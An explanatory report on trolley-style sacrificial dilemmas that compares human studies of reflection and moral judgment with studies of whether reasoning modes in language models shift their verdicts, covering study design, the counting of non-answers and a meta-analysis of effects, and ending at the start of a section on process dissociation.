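# Does reasoning make language models more willing to sacrifice one person to save many?

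## What are sacrificial dilemmas, and what counts as reasoning in a language model?

A sacrificial dilemma is a case in which harming or killing one person, who would otherwise be safe, would prevent greater harm to several others. Moral philosophers invented the best-known cases to test principles about killing, and psychologists later used them to study how ordinary people judge. More recently, researchers have put the same cases to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some report that a model endorses the sacrifice more often if it reasons before it answers. That result depends a good deal on which dilemma they used, what they meant by "reasons", and how they counted replies that were neither a yes nor a no.

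### The switch and the footbridge

The two main sacrificial dilemmas are the switch case and the footbridge case. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, there is no side track, and the only way to save the five is to push a large person off a bridge into the trolley's path, killing that person.

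The philosopher Philippa Foot published the first trolley case in 1967, with the driver making the decision. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, gave the decision to a bystander at a switch. A driver who does nothing kills five people by driving his trolley into them, whereas a bystander who does nothing only lets them die. On Thomson's reading, Foot's explanation was that killing one person is worse than letting five die. That would forbid the bystander from throwing the switch, but Thomson thought he was permitted to throw it.

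Utilitarians judge an act by its results. They consider it acceptable if it maximizes well-being for the greatest number of people (Bago, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022, *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*), so on a simple count of lives, both acts are acceptable. Deontological theories consider the act itself and people's rights and duties, and they do not all agree. A strict one forbids both acts as killings. Others allow the switch but forbid the push, often because of the principle of double effect. Under this principle, roughly, harming someone for the greater good may be permissible if the harm is a foreseen side effect, but not if it is the necessary means (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007, *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*).

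Thomson has a handy test for the difference. Suppose the one person vanished just before the agent acted. Could the agent still save the five? At the switch, yes, since the side track would simply be empty. On the footbridge, no, since nobody would be there to stop the trolley. (The test isn't watertight. Thomson herself bends the side track round into a loop, so that the trolley would come back and hit the five if the one person's body did not stop it. The agent now needs the one, and yet she thinks turning the trolley is still all right.)

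The two families of theory therefore disagree fully about the footbridge but only partly about the switch. Many views on both sides can approve of using the switch, but it is much harder to approve of the push without simply counting lives. This makes the footbridge the more informative case for judging whether a model has become more utilitarian.

Researchers still call a yes in either case a "utilitarian" verdict. Bago and colleagues note that the label describes the answer, not the principle behind it. A yes also does not by itself establish anyone's wider moral outlook.

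### What people answer

*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports the largest survey. About 70,000 visitors to a website saw the switch, loop and footbridge cases in random order. For each case, they saw two pictures of the possible outcomes and chose what "the man in blue" should do. Averaged over countries, 81% chose the sacrifice in the switch case, 72% in the loop case and 51% in the footbridge case, and this ranking was the same in all 42 countries.

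The order is reliable, but the percentages vary between studies, and the 51% looks especially odd beside older figures. Hauser and colleagues asked web visitors whether the act was morally permissible, and 89% said yes to turning a train and 11% to pushing the man. *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018) repeated that experiment with 6,842 participants and found 71% and 17%.

| Study | Question | Switch-type case | Footbridge case |
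|---|---|---|---|
| Hauser and colleagues | Is it permissible? | 89% | 11% |
| *Many Labs 2* | Is it permissible? | 71% | 17% |
| Awad and colleagues | What should he do? | 81% | 51% |

Taken literally, the wording of the question should push the other way. "He should do it" is a stronger claim than "he may do it", so one would expect fewer people to accept it. The sample is a better suspect. About 20,000 of the visitors in the 42-country survey also filled in a questionnaire about themselves, and 75% of those were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had been to college. Awad and colleagues also point to evidence that people born after 1990 accept footbridge-type sacrifices more readily, at rates of about 45 to 60%. Besides, their visitors answered all three cases, whereas Hauser's team counted only each person's first answer, so anyone in the later survey who wanted to be consistent across cases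 had the chance. (The switch-type case in the two permissibility studies also has a passenger on the train making the decision, and no bystander.)

Human approval of the push in the footbridge case varies between studies, so there is no single human rate to compare models against. A model that answers yes to the push 40% of the time is far more utilitarian than Hauser's participants and slightly less utilitarian than Awad's.

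The gap between the two cases has more than one cause. Hauser and colleagues also wrote a matched pair in which the agent throws a switch both times, and the only difference is whether the victim's death is a side effect or a means of saving the others. In that pair, 72% accepted the death as a side effect and 56% accepted it as a means, a difference of 16 points, compared with 78 points between their two classic cases. Shoving the victim probably accounts for some of the rest. Bago and colleagues collected data in 45 countries and found that people in Eastern, Southern and Western countries alike rate a sacrifice as less acceptable when the agent has to use personal force.

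### The dual-process model and its prediction

The psychologist Joshua Greene proposed a dual-process model to explain that gap, and it has shaped most of the later research. *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) summarizes the model as separating quick, effortless, unconscious processing (Type 1), which typically yields deontological verdicts, from slow, effortful, conscious processing (Type 2), which typically yields utilitarian ones. On this account, the thought of pushing a man off a bridge sets off a strong Type 1 response that later deliberation rarely overrides, so most people refuse. The thought of using the switch sets off a weak response or none, so more people choose to save the larger number. If the model is right, people who deliberate more should give more utilitarian verdicts, but experiments that try to make people reflect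 have found only weak support for this.

If Greene's theory carried over to language models, more reasoning would lead to more utilitarian verdicts. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl, 2025) cites Greene's work as a reason to look for such a shift. The prediction is reasonable, but the theory doesn't strictly imply it, because the theory describes a competition between gut reaction and deliberation in human brains. A chatbot that answers "no" in one word has skipped the deliberation, but nobody has shown that its answer comes from anything like a gut reaction. If reasoning does make models more utilitarian, the cause could therefore be unrelated to Greene's theory, and if it doesn't, that is only weak evidence against the theory.

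### What "reasoning" means for a model

A language model writes its reply from left to right, and each new fragment of text depends on all the text before it, so only words that come before the verdict can influence it. In this report, reasoning means text that the model writes before its verdict. Reasons that follow the verdict are a justification, even if the prompt calls them reasoning. For example, *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) used a prompt that asks for a verdict, a yes-or-no judgment, a confidence rating and an ethical label, and only then for two or three sentences of reasoning. If a model fills in that form in order with its thinking turned off, it gives a direct answer followed by a justification.

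Take the footbridge case, ending in the question "Should you push him?" There are four ways to put it.

- **Direct answer.** The researcher adds "Answer only yes or no" and sends the question to an ordinary model. The reply is one word.
- **Step-by-step prompting.** The researcher adds "Think it through step by step, then answer yes or no" and sends it to the same model. The reply might run through the five lives and the man's right not to be killed before it ends in a verdict. The usual name for this written-out reasoning is a chain of thought.
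- **Reasoning model.** The researcher sends the "only yes or no" version to a model such as OpenAI's o1 or DeepSeek-R1. The developers trained these models, largely by reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for good results), to produce a long chain of thought before they answer. The visible reply may still be one word. The text of the reasoning, which the provider may show in full, in summary or not at all, is the reasoning trace.
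- **Thinking mode.** The researcher sends the "only yes or no" version twice to one model that has a setting for reasoning, once with the setting off and once with it on.

Telling a reasoning model to answer only yes or no does not stop it from reasoning first, so studies that use this instruction are easy to misread. Pfeffer and colleagues gave the same prompts, with this instruction, to GPT-4o, an ordinary model, and o1-mini, from the o1 family, which OpenAI advertised as "designed to spend more time thinking". Only GPT-4o answered without reasoning first.

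Their prompt is also unusual because it leaves out the story. It states that the model knows the dilemma and asks whether "I" should push. The model has to supply the details from its training data, so the researchers also asked how many people would die, to check that it was answering about the right case. Training data can still affect the answer when a prompt tells the full story. Madur points out that the classic cases and decades of commentary on them are almost certainly in every current model's training data, so a model may be repeating a textbook's answer.

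### Three comparisons

To find out whether reasoning changes verdicts, a researcher needs replies with and without it, and there are three ways to get them.

One method is to give the same model two prompts, one asking for a direct answer and the other for step-by-step reasoning. Any difference in the answers must then come from the prompt or from chance, as models often vary from one run to the next. "Think it through step by step" makes the model write reasons, but it also makes the request sound more like a philosophy exercise and less like a plea for advice, and that could shift the answer by itself. Trying a few wordings of each prompt would help separate these two effects. Even with many wordings, though, the comparison can't show how training a model to reason affects its verdicts.

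Pfeffer and colleagues compared two different models, which shows how the advice changed for users who moved from GPT-4o to o1-mini. But of the designs, this one gives the weakest evidence about reasoning. Two models can also differ in size, training data and safety training (the stage at which developers teach a model what to decline and how to handle sensitive topics), and any of these could change an answer about pushing a man off a bridge. The researchers sent each dilemma to each model 1,000 times, which estimates each yes rate to within about three percentage points either way, but repetition doesn't show what caused a difference between the models.

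Switching reasoning on and off in one model removes that confusion. Madur did this with five models, changing only the provider's setting and keeping each model's weights (the numbers fixed in training) the same. This is the cleanest of the three, but "off" and "on" are imprecise. The lowest setting for Google's Gemini 3 Flash is "minimal", so that comparison is between very little reasoning and a little more. With reasoning on, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used an average of 33 reasoning tokens (word fragments) per call, while Qwen3.5 used 2,639. If a model's verdicts don't change after 33 tokens of reasoning, that is almost no evidence about the effect of long deliberation.

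Comparing one model's replies with reasoning on and off can also miss the effect of training, because the model has already been trained to reason in both settings. If that training made it more utilitarian in general, both sets of replies would reflect the shift, and the comparison would show no difference. A comparison between two models would include the shift, but mixed with the effects of everything else that differs between them. A large gap between two models is therefore compatible with a small gap between two settings of one model.

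### Counting the replies

People in the trolley surveys had to pick an option, but models often don't pick one. Pfeffer and colleagues sorted replies into "yes", "no", "other" and "N/A". "Other" covers replies that discuss how hard the choice is without making it, which are called *non-committal replies* here. "N/A" covers outright *refusals*, such as "I'm afraid I cannot help with this." Both are *non-answers*, but they probably have different causes. The researchers think a non-committal reply may be a fair acknowledgement that the question is hard, while the refusals in their data most likely came from restrictions on violent content. Such a refusal is weak evidence of what the model would choose if it answered.

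Non-answers matter because they sit in the denominator. Write Y for the number of yes replies, N for the number of no replies and T for the total. The plain yes rate is Y/T, and it always splits into two factors:

Y/T = (Y + N)/T × Y/(Y + N)

The yes rate is the share of responses that give a clear answer, multiplied by the share of those answers that are yes. It can therefore rise because the model is more willing to answer or because more of its clear answers are yes.

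Here is a case with invented numbers, for 1,000 requests about the footbridge with reasoning off and 1,000 with it on.

| | Yes | No | Non-committal | Refusal | Yes rate | Share of clear answers | Yes rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 200 | 200 | 100 | 500 | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| Reasoning on | 400 | 400 | 100 | 100 | 40% | 80% | 50% |

The only change is that the model refuses less often once it reasons, so its yes and no replies both double and its clear answers remain split fifty-fifty. It would be true to report that the model endorses pushing the man twice as often, but this would leave out the equal rise in no replies.

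The yes rate among answers can also mislead. If reasoning turned 150 of the 200 no replies in the first row into refusals and changed nothing else, the yes rate would stay at 20%, but the yes rate among answers would rise from 50% to 80%. Leaving out the non-answers is harmless only if they would have split the same way as the answers, and there is often no way to check that. It is still possible to calculate the lowest and highest yes rates the non-answers could have produced. In the first row, the yes rate would be 20% if all 600 non-answers had been no and 80% if all had been yes. In the second row, the range is 40% to 60%. Because the second range lies inside the first, the invented data don't show whether the model became more or less inclined to say yes.

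Published figures also differ in which responses they leave out. Pfeffer and colleagues give all four counts, but their chart excludes refusals and includes non-committal replies, so its percentages fall between the yes rate among all responses and the yes rate among yes-or-no answers. Madur largely avoids this problem by requiring a yes-or-no judgment in a fixed format, and lost only 37 of 3,000 calls to errors and malformed replies. However, that format gave models no way to express hesitation, even when there was good reason for it.

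## Does making people reflect change their verdicts?

Psychologists were comparing verdicts with and without deliberation long before language models had a reasoning mode to turn on or off. They can't directly control how much people think, so they hurry or distract one group, leave another alone or urge it to reflect, and compare how many in each group accept the sacrifice. Small early experiments seemed to support Greene's dual-process model, in which deliberation favours utilitarian verdicts. Most larger experiments did not, and across 68 studies the average effect is only two or three percentage points and may be zero.

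### Four ways to change how much people think

Rehren, who pooled those 68 studies, sorts the methods into four kinds. The dual-process model makes a prediction for each.

| Method | Example | Predicted effect on utilitarian verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive load | Remember a complicated pattern of dots while judging the case | Fewer |
| Depletion | Judge the case after a sleepless night or a stressful task | Fewer |
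| Induction | Read an instruction to think carefully, or first solve puzzles that reward careful thought | More |
| Time restriction | Answer within seconds, or wait before answering | Fewer with a deadline, more after a wait |

Load takes up mental capacity during the judgment, while depletion is supposed to use it up beforehand, though psychologists dispute whether it can be used up this way. Researchers can also reverse induction by telling people to give the first answer that comes to mind, and the model then predicts fewer utilitarian verdicts.

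The model also predicts a larger effect in cases like the footbridge, where deliberation has a strong gut response to override. Greene and his colleagues therefore recommended testing the model only on *personal* dilemmas, in which the agent seriously injures a particular person, and not merely by redirecting an existing threat. Among those, they preferred *high-conflict* dilemmas, on which people disagree a good deal.

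Each method changes more than how much people think. Rehren notes that a deadline can stop people from understanding the case properly, and that an instruction to think "carefully and logically" hints at the kind of answer the experimenter wants. The second concern applies equally to a prompt that tells a model to think step by step.

### The founding experiments

The best-known cognitive load experiment slowed people's utilitarian answers but did not change how often they gave them. Greene, Morelli and colleagues (2008), in *Cognitive load selectively interferes with utilitarian moral judgment*, gave 82 people personal dilemmas such as the footbridge case. The text appeared one character at a time while a stream of digits ran beneath it. In the load condition, participants also had to press a key whenever they saw a 5. Load added about 0.75 seconds to utilitarian answers and did not slow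 deontological ones.

Greene and colleagues took the delay as direct evidence that controlled thinking contributes to utilitarian judgment. The result fit their prediction of slower utilitarian answers "and/or" fewer of them, but response times are hard to interpret. Jonathan Baron and co-workers found that utilitarian answers are slower in cases like the footbridge, where few people give them, but no slower in cases that split people evenly. Rarity alone may make an answer slower. That doesn't fully explain why the digit task slowed only the utilitarian answers, but it makes the extra 0.75 seconds weaker evidence for a two-stage process.

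*Time and moral judgment* (Suter and Hertwig, 2011) did find that verdicts changed. In the first experiment, 67 psychology students read ten dilemmas, each with the question on a separate page. One group had eight seconds to answer, and the other had to wait three minutes before answering. In the second experiment, 80 students answered at their own pace after being told either to answer quickly and intuitively or to deliberate as long as they liked. The table gives the average share of "no" answers, which meant refusing the sacrifice.

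| Type of dilemma | 8-second limit | 3-minute wait | Told to be intuitive | Told to deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal, harm as a means | 52% | 31% | 50% | 32% |
| Personal, harm as a side effect | 21% | 26% | 22% | 26% |
| Impersonal | 42% | 35% | 41% | 39% |

The difference is statistically significant only in the first row, where it is significant in both experiments. Greene's model predicts this pattern, in which haste leads to more refusals when the agent uses physical force on someone as a means to an end and has no clear effect otherwise. But the first row covers only three dilemmas (a lifeboat, a submarine and a crying baby) and does not include the footbridge.

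Another group in the same study fits Greene's model less well. These 34 students spent the three minutes on a distracting task and then had to answer intuitively. They refused 31% of the time in the means cases, the same rate as the students who had three minutes to deliberate. Suter and Hertwig suggest that unconscious thought can also restrain the first reaction. If so, the students' verdicts changed without the conscious, effortful reasoning that produces such changes in Greene's model. Alternatively, the first reaction may fade on its own after a few minutes.

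The third founding experiment, reported in *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment* (Paxton, Ungar and Greene, 2012), used the Cognitive Reflection Test as a prime. The test is a short set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the most famous one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The tempting answer for the price of the ball is ten cents, but the correct answer is five. Some participants took the test before judging the dilemmas, and others took it afterwards. Those who took it first gave more utilitarian verdicts, supposedly because the puzzles had put them in the habit of doubting their first answer. Rehren lists two samples for this work, of 92 and 72 people.

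All of these samples are small. With 33 or 34 people per group, an experiment can reliably detect only a large effect, so the small experiments that reach significance tend to be those in which chance exaggerated the difference. The first experiment on time pressure found a 21-point gap, but we would expect a published gap of about that size whether the true gap were 21 points or five.

### Larger samples and mixed results

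Florian Cova and many colleagues reran both the digit task, with 85 people, and the Cognitive Reflection Test, with 298, for a project on whether results in experimental philosophy replicate. Pereira (2024) set out to repeat the second study in *Replication of Experiment 1 by Paxton, Unger, and Greene (2012, Cognitive Science)*. Gouiran and Cova (2024) review the evidence in *Intellectually Rigorous but Morally Tolerant* and conclude that the effects of hindering reflection and of promoting it have both been difficult to replicate. The papers they cite for this include one from 2014 by Paxton and Greene themselves, with a third author.

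The largest test of time pressure found a difference opposite to the model's prediction, but it was not statistically significant. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016) asked 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States whether the sacrifice was morally right in four dilemmas. One group had to answer within 35 seconds, while the other had to wait 35 seconds and then had no time limit. The hurried group gave utilitarian verdicts in 48.6% of cases, compared with 45.3% for the delayed group (p = 0.103).

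| Dilemma | Answered within 35 seconds | Waited at least 35 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 66% | 59% |
| Footbridge | 25% | 15% |
| Fumes (a switch diverts poison gas from three patients to one) | 59% | 55% |
| Lifeboat (throwing an injured person overboard) | 46% | 51% |

Some dilemmas showed larger differences than the average. Hurried people were more willing to push the man off the footbridge, by ten points, which was the clearest effect in the experiment (p < 0.001). This is the case where Greene's model most firmly predicts the opposite. Only responses to the lifeboat dilemma tended in the predicted direction.

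Carelessness among hurried people can't fully explain these results. Careless answers would pull every yes rate towards 50%. The footbridge rate did move that way, but the switch rate moved away from 50%, from 59% to 66%.

In a second experiment, Tinghög and colleagues tested cognitive load on 311 Swedish students. The first batch watched a silent interview while trying to ignore words that appeared on the screen. The second batch did the same and also had to remember seven-digit numbers while judging the dilemmas. Overall, 46.0% of verdicts were utilitarian under load and 50.7% without it. This time the difference was in the direction Greene's model predicts, but again it was not significant (p = 0.110). Only the fumes case showed a clear effect, with 69% utilitarian verdicts under load and 80% without it.

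Other load experiments had similarly mixed results. Bastien Trémolière and Jean-François Bonnefon had people hold a dot pattern in memory while they judged cases in which killing one person would save either five or 500. Load reduced utilitarian verdicts when five lives were at stake, as Greene's model predicts, but not when 500 were. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, report that other researchers read the same data the opposite way. The number of lives affected verdicts only under load or time pressure, so people were evidently still counting lives when they had little capacity to spare.

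Zheng, Wang and Tian (2025), in *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?*, found that cognitive load made 102 university students more utilitarian when they had to act to save the larger number. Load made no difference in matching cases where a friend was about to carry out the sacrifice and the student only had to decide whether to stop him. The researchers' explanation is that people with spare mental capacity start to worry about being responsible for a death, and load interrupts that worry. The sample is as small as those of the founding experiments, so the result deserves the same caution.

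Instructions to reflect may also make people less willing to sacrifice one person to save many. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, describes a study in which people who thought about the reasons for their choices became more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences. Of the methods tried on people, this is probably the closest to step-by-step prompting, so the result is a reason not to assume that looking for reasons will mostly favour saving the larger number.

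### The average over 68 studies

Studies have found effects in both directions, so an average is useful. Rehren looked for English-language experiments on adults that used any of the four methods and asked for a moral judgment, such as whether someone should act or whether the act is acceptable. He excluded studies that asked only what participants themselves would do. He found 48 articles and could calculate effects for 44 of them, which contain 68 studies and 14,003 participants. None of the other four had reported a significant effect, so leaving them out, if anything, makes the evidence for the dual-process model look stronger.

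He expressed every result as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples. A positive g means that the group with more opportunity to deliberate gave more utilitarian verdicts. The pooled value was g = 0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.12 and p = 0.057. Since p is above 0.05, the lower limit must be slightly below zero before rounding. The data are therefore compatible with no average effect or with one as large as about 0.12.

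We can convert g into percentage points if we assume that everyone leans towards the sacrifice to some degree, that these leanings follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that people say yes if their leaning is above a fixed threshold.

1. If 50% say yes without extra reflection, the threshold is at the average leaning.
2. Suppose reflection moves everyone's leaning up by 0.06. The share above the threshold is now Φ(0.06), where Φ(x) is the share of a normal curve that lies below x standard deviations above its average.
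3. Φ(0.06) is 0.524, so the yes rate rises from 50% to 52.4%, or by 2.4 points.
4. At the upper limit of the interval, Φ(0.12) is 0.548, a rise of 4.8 points.

A logistic curve, the usual alternative to the normal one, gives rises of 2.7 and 5.4 points. So g = 0.06 corresponds to a rise of two to three points, and g = 0.12 to a rise of about five. The rise is smaller further from 50%. Starting from 15%, the share who accepted the push after a delay in the three-country experiment, it would be about 1.5 points for g = 0.06 and 3 for g = 0.12.

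The calculation assumes that reflection shifts everyone's leaning by the same amount and doesn't move the threshold. It also treats a standard deviation of people's ratings, or of their average rating over several dilemmas, as a standard deviation of these hidden leanings. The three-country experiment allows a rough check of that last step. Its p-value and sample size imply that the gap of 3.3 points was about a tenth of a standard deviation, so one standard deviation was about 34 points, and 0.06 of that is about 2 points.

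A single experiment would need about 4,400 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small (g = 0.06). The time-pressure experiment by Tinghög and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.17 standard deviations, almost three times Rehren's average. Quinlan and Cohen's claim that low statistical power can't explain the team's null results is therefore true only of larger effects. Studies of models have the same problem. Even the 1,000 replies per dilemma in the comparison of GPT-4o and o1-mini would be too few to reliably detect a shift as small as the one in humans from a 50% baseline.

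### Publication bias and the corrected estimates

Even 0.06 may be too high, because journals are more likely to publish small studies that found an effect. Rehren plotted each published effect against its precision. Without bias, imprecise studies should scatter evenly on both sides of the average. He found almost no imprecise studies with negative effects, and the plot was significantly lopsided (p = 0.001). Peer-reviewed studies averaged g = 0.08, while unpublished work such as theses averaged −0.05. That difference just missed significance, and only 12 of the 109 effects came from unpublished work.

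Rehren then tried two corrections. The first, trim-and-fill, adds imaginary studies to the sparse side of the plot until it is symmetrical. It added 17, which lowered the estimate to −0.02 (interval −0.09 to 0.05). The second, PET-PEESE, uses the relation between studies' imprecision and their effects to estimate the effect in a perfectly precise study. That gave −0.11 (interval −0.20 to −0.02), which would mean that deliberation makes people *less* utilitarian. But PET-PEESE is known to over-correct, so he thinks the figure may be better read as a sign of no effect.

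The table lists these estimates alongside those for the main subgroups. The last column gives the same conversion from a 50% baseline, rounded to whole points.

| Studies from Rehren's analysis | g | 95% interval | Change from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.06 | 0.00 to 0.12 | +2 points |
| All, corrected by trim-and-fill | −0.02 | −0.09 to 0.05 | −1 point |
| All, corrected by PET-PEESE | −0.11 | −0.20 to −0.02 | −4 points |
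| Personal dilemmas only | 0.03 | −0.06 to 0.13 | +1 point |
| High-conflict personal dilemmas only | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 | +2 points |
| Successful manipulation check | 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.21 | +4 points |
| Two or more methods combined | −0.09 | −0.18 to 0.00 | −4 points |

The results for personal dilemmas fit Greene's model least well. The model predicts the largest effect for these dilemmas, but their average effect was smaller than that for impersonal ones, although not significantly. Restricting the analysis to high-conflict cases hardly improved the fit. Rehren also pooled 12 studies that used process dissociation, which estimates concern for outcomes separately from aversion to causing harm, and found an effect of g = 0.11 on concern for outcomes. The interval, from −0.01 to 0.23, again just includes zero.

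Although the average effect is small, the effects varied far more than chance would explain, and about 81% of the total variation lay between different effects within the same study. In the three-country experiment, for example, haste raised the yes rate on the footbridge and, if anything, lowered it in the lifeboat. Reflection may well matter in particular cases and in different directions, but that is a weaker claim than "reflection makes people utilitarian", and nobody has yet shown how to predict reliably which direction a new case will go.

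### Were the manipulations too weak?

The most natural defence of the dual-process model is that the experiments never changed how much people deliberated. Gouiran and Cova, who are not defending the model, also think this may be why the effects are hard to replicate. A written instruction to think carefully may have no effect, and people who are remembering a pattern of dots may still have plenty of mental capacity left to deliberate.

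Manipulation checks test separately whether a manipulation worked. In the studies where it did, Rehren found a significant average effect of g = 0.11. This is the best evidence for the defence that weak manipulations were hiding a real effect, because if they were, one would expect a larger average in the studies whose manipulations worked.

But there are reasons not to rely on this result. The average for successful checks did not differ significantly from the averages for failed or missing ones. Rehren calculated separate averages for more than twenty subgroups, and about one would probably be significant by chance. The averages for European samples and student samples were also significant, at 0.15 each, and he knows of no version of the model that explains either. He also did not correct the 0.11 for publication bias, a correction that pulled the overall average below zero.

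Many of the checks are also fairly easy to pass. The most common kind compares response times, but we would expect people with a deadline to answer sooner, and spending less time isn't quite the same as reasoning less. Tinghög and colleagues used a better check, a choice between a bowl with 9 winning jellybeans out of 100 and a bowl with 1 out of 10. The small bowl gives better odds, but 33.8% of people chose the large one under time pressure, compared with 18.3% after a delay. Time pressure therefore did make people worse at a simple reasoning task. However, the limit was 7 seconds for the jellybeans and 35 for the dilemmas, which may have left people enough time to think about the dilemmas.

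Rehren has two replies. First, if the manipulations don't work, the experiments that used them are uninformative, and neither their successes nor their failures are evidence about the model. Second, if weakness were the problem, studies that combine several methods, such as a deadline and an instruction to answer fast, should show the largest effect. Their effect was −0.09, in the opposite direction to the one the model predicts. That group includes four online studies by Alejandro Rosas and David Aguilar-Pardo, with 2,264 participants in total, in which people with little time gave *more* utilitarian verdicts.

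A defender of the model could also point to methods that Rehren didn't include. Some researchers think that reading a dilemma in a foreign language makes people deliberate more. Rehren replies that the evidence favours another explanation, that a foreign language creates distance and dulls emotion. Sad moods may also encourage careful thought. Rehren knows of two experiments on mood and dilemmas, and neither clearly supports the model. He did not search for others, which he admits is a limitation.

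Defenders of the dual-process model could also object that sacrificial dilemmas are a poor measure of utilitarian thinking, or that a meta-analysis of weak studies is itself weak. Rehren has some sympathy with both objections. Many of the studies were small, and very few had registered their plans in advance. But most of the evidence for the model also comes from sacrificial dilemmas, and much of it from the same small studies, so defenders who discard them would have little support left for the model.

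Quinlan and Cohen go further and argue that no such experiment could refute the model. The model doesn't specify how strong the gut response is in a given dilemma, or how it competes with deliberation. A researcher who finds no effect can therefore always say that the dilemma didn't provoke the gut response. They add that researchers can attribute a yes to utilitarian reasoning only if people use no other kind of reasoning, each kind always leads to its own verdict, and nobody makes mistakes. An even split between yes and no could just as well come from guessing.

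The point about interpretation is good, and it applies to language models as much as to people. The charge that nothing could refute the theory seems overstated. The theory predicts that load will lower the yes rate, and Quinlan and Cohen themselves count the failures to confirm this against it. But it doesn't predict the size of the effect. If its defenders had said in advance that reflection should add at least ten points to the yes rate on average, Rehren's interval would have ruled that out.

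### People who say yes at once

It is also possible that the manipulations work but the theory is wrong about people's first response. Greene's model assumes that people first reject sacrificing one person in cases like the footbridge, and that deliberation may then correct this response. Bence Bago and Wim De Neys tested this in two-response studies, where people gave the first answer that came to mind and then answered the same dilemma again after thinking it over. In the study that Rehren included, people had to give their first answer under time pressure while remembering a pattern of dots.

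Quinlan and Cohen report the approximate results. The last row of the table is what remains after the other three.

| First answer | Second answer | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 74% |
| No | Yes | 11% |
| No | No | 10% |
| Yes | No | 5% |

About 85% of the final answers were utilitarian, and in roughly seven out of eight of those cases the person had already given that answer at the first attempt. Most of these people didn't need slow deliberation to reach it.

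The same figures also give Greene some support. The yes rate rose from about 79% to about 85% between the two answers. About half of those who first said no changed their minds, compared with about one in sixteen of those who first said yes. Reflection changed few verdicts, but the changes were usually toward yes, as Greene predicts. People who have already answered once may also want to look consistent, in which case the second answer would be a poor measure of what reflection can do.

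Bago and De Neys proposed a hybrid model to account for such results. In this model, a dilemma can trigger a utilitarian and a deontological intuition at the same time. The stronger one determines the first answer, and later thinking is more likely to reverse that answer if the two are close in strength. Time pressure or cognitive load would then push people towards whichever intuition was stronger in that dilemma, which could explain why the experiments disagree. However, a theory this flexible can explain almost any result afterwards, unless someone measures the strength of the two intuitions beforehand. Zheng and colleagues did, however, use it to predict that load would raise utilitarian verdicts when the sacrifice required action and not change them when it did not.

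Reflection could have a small average effect in cases like the switch because most people accept the sacrifice from the start, leaving few to persuade. That can't explain the small effect on the footbridge, where most people say no both at first and after reflection. Many of those answers could change to yes, but the pooled effect for personal dilemmas is only 0.03.

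## Are reflective people more utilitarian, and what does a "yes" measure?

Experiments that make people reflect hardly change their verdicts, but psychologists have also studied whether people who are more reflective to begin with give different verdicts. In ordinary dilemmas the link is uncertain. It becomes clearer when researchers separate concern for the five from indifference to the one, since either can lead a person to accept the sacrifice.

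### Reflective style and verdicts

Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues (2020), in *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures*, report eight studies of the link between reflectiveness and utilitarian judgment. Some participants filled in questionnaires about how much they enjoy hard thinking or how fairly they treat opposing views. Others took the Cognitive Reflection Test, which includes the bat-and-ball problem, or judged whether syllogisms were valid, including some with believable conclusions that don't follow from the premises. Four of the studies used learning tasks that measure how far people plan ahead, because people may exaggerate their thoughtfulness on questionnaires.

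| Studies | People | Measure of reasoning | Dilemmas | Link with utilitarian answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a and 1b | 1,127 and 109 | Questionnaires, syllogisms, Cognitive Reflection Test | Ordinary | Inconclusive |
| 2 | 50 | Thickness of a brain region involved in reasoning | Ordinary | Positive |
| 3a to 3e | 2,125 in total | All the tests and questionnaires above, plus learning tasks | Half ordinary, half with harm that doesn't pay | Positive |

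(These samples add up to 3,411 people, although the paper's text gives a total of 4,204.)

In the first two studies, better or keener reasoners tended to give more utilitarian verdicts on every measure except one questionnaire, but the pooled link did not differ significantly from zero. The researchers also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. It favoured "no link" by 2.45 to 1, too little to settle the matter. Study 1a may have missed a real link because it measured people's reasoning in 2017, up to twelve years after they had judged the dilemmas, and relied on their reasoning having stayed much the same.

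In the brain study, people with a thicker right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex accepted more sacrifices. The study had 50 participants, so this is weak evidence, and cortical thickness doesn't show how long people thought about the dilemmas.

Even a strong correlation would not show that reflecting changes verdicts. Suppose 60 of 100 reflective people and 50 of 100 unreflective people accept a sacrifice, and nobody in either group would change their answer after another hour's thought. Reflective style and verdicts are then correlated at about 0.10, but further reflection has no effect. The groups might differ because reflective people have more often taken a philosophy class, or because they settled their views on such cases years ago. Patil and colleagues raise another possibility, that better reasoners react less strongly to the thought of harming someone.

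The comparison of GPT-4o with o1-mini has the same weakness. Turning reasoning on and off in one model is closer to the experiments in which psychologists hurried people or told them to think.

### Process dissociation

In an ordinary dilemma, anyone who accepts the harm also chooses the better outcome, so the answer can't show whether the harm or the outcome mattered to them. Process dissociation adds cases in which causing the harm doesn't lead to the better outcome. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* explains that the method comes from memory research. The psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski adapted it to moral dilemmas.

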